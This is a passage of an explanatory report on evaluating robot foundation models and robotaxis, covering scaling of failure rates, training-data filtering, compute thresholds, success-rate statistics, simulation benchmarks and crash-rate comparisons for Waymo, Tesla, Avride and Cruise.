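Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests and has not released the model, so nobody else has confirmed the jump. The company also tested the model on 39 tasks before giving it any robot data. Because 27 of those tasks come from a public dataset, outsiders could repeat part of the work with their own model.

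Generalist says that GEN-1 shakes a bag to settle an object inside and reaches for falling things, without specific training in either. These habits are often useful, but the company acknowledges that they can also be a liability. A robot that grabs at a falling knife may hit the person next to it, and nobody could tell from a formula for average prediction error that the habit had appeared.

### The cost of precision

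Factories need robots that almost never fail, and the last few failures are the most expensive to remove. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured this by training simulated arms to copy demonstrations. In one task, the arm pushed a square peg into a square hole, and the researchers varied the clearance, meaning the gap between the two. At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, N:

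failure rate = k × N^(−α)

The constants k and α depend on the task. If α is 0.5, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations. Cutting it from 10% to 0.1%, a factor of 100, then takes 100², or 10,000, times as many demonstrations. If 1,000 demonstrations gave 10% failure, reaching 0.1% would take 10 million. At 20 seconds each, a person would have to steer the robot for more than 55,000 hours to teach it one task.

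With a clearance of 6 mm, α was 0.49, very close to the value in this example. At 10 mm, α was 0.72, and the same improvement would take about 600 times the data. At 4 mm, α was only 0.19, and the same improvement would take more than 30 billion times the data.

Even a modest target becomes impractical as the gap narrows. The paper's fitted constants imply these requirements for 90% success:

| Clearance | α | Demonstrations needed for 90% success |
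|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | About 3,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | About 36,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | About 200,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | About 25 million |

(The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. These figures use base 2, which makes its two scaling formulas agree.)

The larger numbers are extrapolations, since the training sets were of the order of 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. The second formula describes how the requirement grows as the clearance, P, approaches a limit, c:

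log N = m / (P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the target success rate. As P approaches c, the fraction grows so large that no realistic amount of data is enough. For the peg task, c was 2.35 mm.

Changing the system can raise or lower this limit. c rose to 3.85 mm without the wrist camera, and fell to 1.27 mm when the demonstrations showed one direct push instead of several small corrections at the edge of the hole. The program that produced the direct pushes failed about half the time at 5 mm, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to copy. A developer stuck at 95% may gain more from a better camera or clearer demonstrations than from another year of recording.

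These results are for robots imitating demonstrations in simulation. Reinforcement learning may follow a different curve, and the robots described earlier that practised in the real world improved quickly at precise jobs such as plugging in a cable. Still, if accidents become rarer in the same way as these failures, collecting more demonstrations would be a very expensive way to make rare accidents extremely rare.

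### Whether the training data reveals what a robot can do

Recent results suggest that a safety reviewer could not learn all of a robot's abilities from a list of its training tasks, although people disagree about how far those abilities extend beyond the training data.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot data. Their search for related recordings found only two of a robot closing an air fryer and some recordings of a different arm in the public DROID dataset, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The robot failed when it was given one instruction for the whole job, but succeeded when a person coached it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

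The researchers then used the coaching instructions to train the high-level policy that gives π0.7 its next instruction. After that, the robot did the job without a person about as well as it had with coaching. Nobody had recorded new movements for it to copy, so a list of the recorded movements would not have changed.

π0.7 also transferred a skill to another body. The company had recorded smaller robots folding clothes, but had no folding data from a pair of large UR5e industrial arms. The model folded shirts with those arms 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who were also trying it on those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, although people steering the smaller robots had usually approached it at an angle.

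The model may have achieved the air-fryer result by combining similar examples from its training data, which would be less impressive than working out a new task. The Decoder found that in the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues call the recordings "quite different" from their test, but accept that they can't be certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills. Researchers have had the same argument about language models, whose training text may contain the test questions.

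Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model separates old from new more clearly. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a humanoid tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A version with the same task training but without the human-behaviour data from Index succeeded 9% of the time. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced the results in September.

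Figure counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure, and a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test. 腾讯科技 points out that the company had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. The experiment shows that human data helped the robot use known skills in unfamiliar surroundings, but it gives little evidence about whether such data would help with chores the robot had never learned.

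The list of tasks a robot was trained on is therefore a reasonable guide to what it does reliably, but a poor guide to everything it might be able to do. Ai and colleagues say π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A 60% success rate may be too low for a useful product, but it is high for a dangerous action. The harm is the same whether the robot invented the action or pieced it together from near matches.

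### Removing dangerous skills from the data

A developer could try to keep a robot from learning something dangerous by deleting the relevant recordings from its training data, much as the developer of a language model can remove documents about making biological weapons. Removing documents is most likely to work when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and rarely appears in ordinary text.

Most dangerous physical skills are also ordinary ones. In EgoScale, a robot learns to draw liquid from one tube with a syringe and inject it into another, and the movements are the same for medicine and poison. A robot that learns to slice courgettes also learns to use a knife. Developers could filter out recordings of people loading guns, but removing everything that involves gripping, cutting, pouring or pushing would leave very little to train on.

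Deleting the bad examples may not work either if the model can follow instructions that contradict its data. In π0.7's recordings, robots put dishes in a tub and rubbish in the bin. When Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to do the reverse, it could put the dishes in the bin, which its predecessors had struggled to do. This makes the robot more useful, but it also means the robot can put an object somewhere harmful even if nothing in its data shows that object going there.

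One experiment suggests that heavy filtering would make robots worse at new tasks. Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data, and it did much worse on new tasks than a version trained without a random 20%. Variety in the data evidently helps the model recombine skills. A developer could make a robot less capable of unexpected actions by narrowing its training, but the robot would lose some of the flexibility that customers pay for. The experiment didn't target a hazardous skill, so it doesn't show whether more selective filtering could work.

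A determined customer who can train the robot's model further might also restore a deleted skill, perhaps within a few hours. After pretraining on human video and a short stage of matched human and robot data, EgoScale's model learned to fold shirts from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and scored 88%.

### Why compute thresholds may miss robots

Regulators can't easily list every skill a model might acquire, so some use the amount of training computation as a rough sign of danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

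Robot models can be much smaller than this. Zheng and colleagues used 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips for the main stage of EgoScale's training, which had 100,000 steps with 8,192 examples in each. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Assuming 3 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per example, the total is:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 1,000 × 8,192 × 100,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²²

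This is nearly 700 times below the threshold. The size and token count are guesses, but even if each were five times too low, the total would stay below 10²⁵.

The computation used to pretrain a robot model's backbone may also count toward the threshold. π0.7's backbone is the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Google trained on about 4 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took roughly 10²³ operations, so π0.7's robot training would have to use about a hundred times as many to reach the threshold.

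The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the AI Act's computation threshold, but only if the model counts as general-purpose under the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as one indication of this, so a robot policy that outputs only joint angles may not qualify, however much computation was used to train it.

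Some robot developers could soon pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations anyway. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $4 an hour to rent, that much computation costs about $11 million. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for its Helix models, according to 腾讯科技. Frontier language models that control robots are probably above the threshold already, because they were trained on so much text and code.

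The threshold would then cover the robots whose models took the most computation to train, which are not necessarily the ones most likely to injure somebody. Training computation doesn't measure how hard a machine can push or how close people stand to it, and a heavy industrial arm can use a much smaller policy than a toy does.

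## Measuring how often a robot succeeds

A robot's training data and training computation are poor predictors of what it can do, so somebody has to run it and count how often it succeeds. This takes much longer than testing a language model, because a robot attempts one task at a time and a person usually has to put everything back after each attempt.

Suppose testers want to compare three policies on three tasks, in both familiar and altered conditions, with 50 attempts at each combination. Those 900 attempts would take 75 hours at five minutes each, and every new version of a policy would need its own tests.

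No two attempts are identical. A bracket lands a few millimetres from its last position, the sunlight moves across the bin, and the gripper's rubber pads wear down. If testers run the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one may succeed more often only because the light changed.

### Running a fair test

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, shows how to deal with these problems. The institute calls a policy trained on many tasks a "large behavior model". The researchers trained such policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained them further on individual tasks. They compared these policies with ones trained from scratch on a single task, using 1,800 attempts on real robots at tasks that included coring an apple and laying a breakfast table.

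A test needs a fixed rule for what counts as success. The Toyota testers answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple and whether it had dropped it. For the bracket-picking arm, success might mean that the bracket lies flat on the belt within 20 seconds and everything else is still in the bin.

The time limit on each attempt can change the success rate considerably. Toyota's robots were unexpectedly better at turning a mug the right way up in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt after a set time, but the people testing the real robots decided when to stop. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to about the same level as in simulation.

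To keep the conditions equal, the Toyota team ran all the policies from one starting arrangement, in random order, before starting the next. Between attempts, the tester looked at a picture of the correct arrangement laid over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. The tester didn't know which policy was controlling the robot and so couldn't favour one.

People still make mistakes when they score attempts. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed about success in 2.31% of cases. That much disagreement hardly matters when comparing a policy that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time. But a tester couldn't measure a 1% failure rate this way, because scoring errors could outnumber the failures.

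Testers also need to count every time a person helps. If somebody pushes a bracket back within reach and the arm then puts it on the belt, the arm hasn't done the job alone. Figure counted any safety intervention as a failure when it tested its humanoid in 30 homes. A company that left out the attempts that needed an intervention would report a higher success rate for the same robot.

The Toyota researchers made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, because a test that every policy passes can't show which is best. They warn that a tester can easily raise or lower a success rate by changing the starting positions. A 90% success rate therefore means little without a description of the task.

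Even 50 attempts per policy were often too few to show which policy was better. When success rates are near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between two equally good policies. Detecting a gap of two points would take about 100 times as many attempts. Giving credit for each completed step extracted more information from the same attempts. On five long tasks that were new to the robots, the policies with broad training had a clearly higher success rate on only two, but they were clearly better on four when the researchers gave partial credit.

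After finishing the tests, the researchers discovered an error in how they had processed the training data, and they say it may have affected some results. Their statistics also describe only the policies they tested, and training again on the same data could produce a better or worse one.

### What a success rate of 96% means

If a robot succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts, its measured success rate is 96%, but its true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If testers repeated the 50 attempts many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

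The simplest formula for this range doesn't work well near 100%. For 48 successes in 50 attempts, it gives 90.6% to 101.4%, and no robot can succeed more than 100% of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the interval is 86.5% to 98.9%, so the robot could fail from about once in 90 attempts to once in seven. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval is 94.6% to 97.0%, or from about one failure in 33 attempts to one in 18.

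This matters for one of the most widely reported robot results of 2026. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the company's tests of it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them in the right containers, a job much like that of the bracket-picking arm. The VLA moved the robot's arms and hands, and Gemini Robotics ER did the planning.

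The robot succeeded 96% of the time. But *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the production line. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside the project can calculate the confidence interval. If there were 50, the robot might fail more than one time in eight. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line, which is encouraging but doesn't make the 96% any more precise.

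It also matters whether the 96% refers to single brackets or to complete sets. If it refers to single brackets and a car needs ten, the robot would assemble a complete set without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰).

Success per task also differs from success per movement. In Rachman and colleagues' example, a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and 99% of them go as intended, which leaves 100 mistakes. Suppose that moving one bracket takes 20 movements and that all of them must go right. The robot would then succeed with only 82% of brackets. To succeed with 96%, it would need to get 99.8% of its movements right. It would still fail with about 20 of the 500 brackets it handled each day, and somebody might have to pick up each of those.

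Google also tested the model in its laboratories on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
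| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Some of these gains are far too large to be due to chance, given any reasonable number of attempts. But these seven tasks are probably among the most improved. Google's overall figure is a relative increase of 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, while success with the mug rose from 29% to 75%, a relative increase of 159%. The perfect score with the tongs may also overstate how reliable the policy is. If it came from 20 attempts, a policy that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it.

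### Benchmarks in physics simulators

A simulator can reset scenes and score attempts automatically. The original version of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that many VLA developers use, has become too easy. Several models score above 95% on it, largely because the test scenes closely resemble the training demonstrations.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the tasks by changing the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects and the noise in the camera image. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%.

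Newer models do much better. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the success rates of several models that had trained only on the original tasks, including these three:

| What changed | OpenVLA (2024) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | LaST₀ (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% | 80.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 36.3% |
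| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 68.8% |
| All tasks | 15.6% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

Changes in the robot's starting position remain a serious weakness. The paper's method raised success to 88.4% when the camera viewpoint changed, but added only 0.3 percentage points when the starting position changed. This would matter in a warehouse, where an arm may start each job from wherever the last one left it.

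The high scores for reworded instructions are harder to interpret, because a model can succeed either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring the instruction and acting on the scene alone. Fei and colleagues found that models often ignored the instruction, which matches the result of the test with meaningless letters in *LIBERO-PRO*, another altered version of the benchmark. In *LIBERO-PRO*, success rates also fell sharply when the objects' positions or the task itself changed.

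Small details of a benchmark can also affect the scores. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 tasks and that a model attempts each one once. In six of the seven categories, the official instruction ends with a leftover label, such as "table 1", that nobody would say to a real robot. The model receives this label as part of the request.

With so many attempts, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 73% extends less than one percentage point either way. That interval applies only to success in the simulator. The same policy's success rate on a real robot can be very different, as it was for MolmoBot's door-opening policy.

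*PolaRiS* (2025) tries to narrow this gap by copying real scenes. A user scans a room, a robot and some objects, and the software builds a three-dimensional model of each from many small, coloured blobs that together look realistic from any angle. The user then combines the models into a test scene. The aim is for policies to have the same ranking and relative performance in the copy as on real robots. The scans capture an object's shape and appearance but not how heavy or slippery it is, so the developer still has to estimate those properties.

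### Sharing the work among laboratories

Institutions can also divide the work of testing among themselves. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) organised tests at seven academic institutions that all had the same type of robot arm. It let the tasks and rooms vary, and compared seven policies in pairs, with more than 600 comparisons in total. The paper reports that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site.

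Language-model developers use a similar method, in which people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In both cases, a program can turn the choices into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players. In one common method, each policy has a strength, s, and the chance that policy A beats policy B is:

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their comparisons. The program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so it can rank two policies even if nobody has compared them directly. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons would give about 29 per pair if testers spread them evenly.

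The variety of rooms and tasks makes it harder for a policy to get a high rating just because it suits one laboratory's table and lighting. But a rating shows only which policy is better, not whether either one works well or is safe. If policy A completes three tasks in 100 and policy B completes one, A may have by far the higher rating and still be useless.

### Generated video as a test world

A video generator can create test scenes that would be expensive or dangerous to set up. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* using Veo 2, a Google model that generates video from text. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict what a robot's four cameras would see after a given series of movements.

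To test a policy, the researchers give it a starting image and an instruction. The policy outputs one second of movements, Veo generates the resulting camera images, and the policy uses them to choose its next movements. This continues for eight seconds, and then a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The researchers compared these predictions with more than 1,600 attempts on real two-armed robots. They tested eight versions of a Gemini policy with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were written in a different language.

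Two measures compare the simulator's predicted success rates with the real ones. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of those differences, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

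Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time on a real robot, but the simulator predicts 55%, 60% and 20%. The simulator ranks the best two in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10 to the MMRV, and the third contributes 0. The MMRV is therefore 0.20 / 3, or about 0.07. The correlation between the real and predicted rates is 0.94, even though every prediction is 10 to 25 percentage points too low.

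Veo's predictions also ranked the eight policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could use the system to choose the best version of a policy, but not to find out whether that version succeeds often enough.

The researchers also used an image editor to change the scenes by adding soft toys as distractions, putting a coloured cloth in the background or replacing the object the robot had to move. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. However, these figures come from very few conditions. With only four conditions, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

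The videos also showed why the robot failed. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which was in its training data.

A developer can partly correct a biased simulator by testing some scenes both in the simulator and on the real robot. Suppose the video model Veo predicts a 60% success rate over 5,000 scenes. If the robot is tested in 50 of those scenes and its success rate is 20 percentage points higher than Veo predicted for them, a better estimate for the full set is 80%. This estimate is still uncertain because the correction comes from only 50 real attempts. A correction measured on ordinary scenes may also be wrong for unusual ones, which are the hardest to test in reality.

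The most useful safety application may be searching for dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, depending on how the robot carried it out. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers set up both scenes with props and a real robot, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

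This search can find dangers without risking injury, but it can't show that no others exist. Veo has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If Veo fails to show a gripper catching a finger, the attempt will look safe to the person scoring the video. The videos also miss any danger that develops after eight seconds.

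### The harm that a success rate doesn't count

Suppose two robots each succeed with 960 of 1,000 brackets. One stops and waits for help in all 40 of its failures. The other does so in 38 of its failures and hits a worker's arm in the remaining two. Both have a 96% success rate, and the second may look better if it works faster.

Successful attempts can also include dangerous movements. A test that scores only where the bracket ended up doesn't count near misses, and neither did the reward in Physical Intelligence's espresso training. A tester could also record collisions, excessive force and how close the robot came to a person, then report a rate for each type of harm as well as for success.

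Developers do collect some of this information. Google DeepMind says in its model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) that it tracked collision rates and the quality of the robot's movements. The card gives success rates on two robots, up to 53.3% on one and up to 75.6% on the other, but no collision rates.

Google did report a safety result for Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to 智东西, a new method that adjusts the robot's movements while it works raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If the robot had safely completed half of its tasks near people, a relative increase of 43% would bring the rate to about 72%, while an increase of 43 percentage points would bring it to 93%.

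The same model completes tasks 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor. Some of that may come from hesitating less. But if the arm also moves faster, a collision could do more damage. An arm moving 30% faster has 69% more kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

Rates of rare, serious harm also take far more attempts to measure. If the chance of a collision is q per attempt, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. After 1,000 attempts without a collision, a tester can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, a robot handling 500 brackets a day would have three collisions every two days. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million attempts without a collision. Any laboratory is unlikely to run that many, but a large fleet of robotaxis could easily do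 so.

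## Road vehicles and the evidence that serious harm is rare

Robotaxis have driven enough miles for researchers to measure rates of harm that they could not measure in a laboratory. In the United States, robotaxi operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody behind the wheel, so anyone can calculate its crash rate by dividing crashes by miles.

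### Why rare harm takes so many miles to measure

A benchmark of driving scenes can show whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in each scene. But people chose the scenes, so the score doesn't show how often the car will encounter a scene it handles badly. Measuring that frequency requires data from miles driven in ordinary traffic.

The rule for robot attempts without a collision also works for miles without a death. After n such miles, the highest plausible death rate is about 3/n per mile. Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied this rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet must drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would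 need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A single death during testing, whoever caused it, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish a car's safety before its release.

The calculation uses a car's mileage and ignores everything else an engineer knows about the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a safety researcher objects that nobody would build a car without good reasons to expect it to be safe. It makes more sense to ask how much the miles add to those reasons.

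Suppose an engineer thinks a car's death rate is either one tenth or three times that of human drivers. After the car drives 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who was 90% confident of the lower rate should be 99.5% confident, while one who started at 10% should have reached only 72%. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the conclusion depends heavily on how confident people were before the driving began.

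### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove more than 90 million of those miles in the first half of that year, so a fleet of this size can drive 275 million miles in about a year and a half.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of traffic. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. A crash counts regardless of who caused it, and an injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.

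| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's own count.)

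The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. Rear-end injury crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers probably cause most of these by hitting a Waymo from behind. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cites an independent finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

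An earlier version of the comparison passed peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. They found that Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and that no type of crash was significantly more common. Waymo conducted the research itself, though the crash reports and mileage are public.

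The independent finding comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. It used a different method, in which researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and decided which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure.

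Sorting the crashes took a lot of judgement, since the researchers classed only 22% of 736 as reportable. But they would have had to miss about two thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for its true rate to equal the human rate.

Insurance claims provide a third check, because people claim for damage whether or not the police file a report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. The study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

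### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars may drive on easier roads than human drivers do, so the company weights the human crash rate by the parts of each city where its cars drive. This usually raises the human rate, because dense districts have more crashes. The weighting doesn't account for the time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. The results also don't apply to freeways or to snow, which the cities in the comparison rarely get.

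NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries aren't corrected this way, so they probably make human drivers look slightly better than they are.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of measure can matter. IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes there than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog NYC suggests that the low figure may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small.

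Some critics think that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for everyone else. But if they caused half of all injury crashes in a tenth of the miles, the remaining drivers would have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68% lower.

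Waymo also keeps changing its software, and it combines the miles driven by every version. The overall reduction has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The reduction is now 82% over all miles, 97% of which came after those first 7.1 million. But a bad release could go unnoticed in a total this large. If one version tripled the injury rate for 10 million miles, it would add about 13 crashes and lower the overall reduction by only one percentage point.

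Waymo's remote staff sometimes help its cars. Waymo says that its crash rates measure the service as it runs, including this help, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The rates are a fair measure of past safety, but they reflect the cars and staff together and might rise if Waymo had many more cars for each member of staff.

The evidence is weakest on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, which is too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described the collision as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

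Zipper (2026) asks *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* and answers "We Don't Know". He is right about deaths, but three methods with different weaknesses all show large reductions in injuries, and it is hard to think of a single error that could explain all three results.

### What Tesla and other companies publish

None of this supports a conclusion about robotaxis in general. According to IIHS, companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former subsidiary of General Motors, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it includes every company, but it can't show how often a company's cars crash.

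Tesla publishes the average distance between collisions for customers' cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes while a person watches the road. It counts a collision if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. The figure reflects the software and the person working together, so it can't be compared directly with Waymo's. If the person prevents nine out of ten crashes, for example, the software alone would crash ten times as often.

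Much of what regulators have on Tesla is unresolved. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes where it suspected driver assistance was in use, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The agency did conclude in 2024 that drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's older system, had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

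Tesla's driverless cars are newer. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The agency opened a file in October to decide whether to investigate, and the file lists no crashes.

Other companies' cars make mistakes too. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026) describes 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles. In August, the company recalled all 223 cars with the affected software.

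### Cruise: the wrong response after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her before stopping. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

According to Cruise's recall filing, the software detected a collision but classified it as an impact from the side, so the car followed its programmed response to a minor side impact and tried to move out of traffic, which is usually sensible. The software had also lost track of the woman once she was under the car, although one of the cameras still showed her legs. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault.

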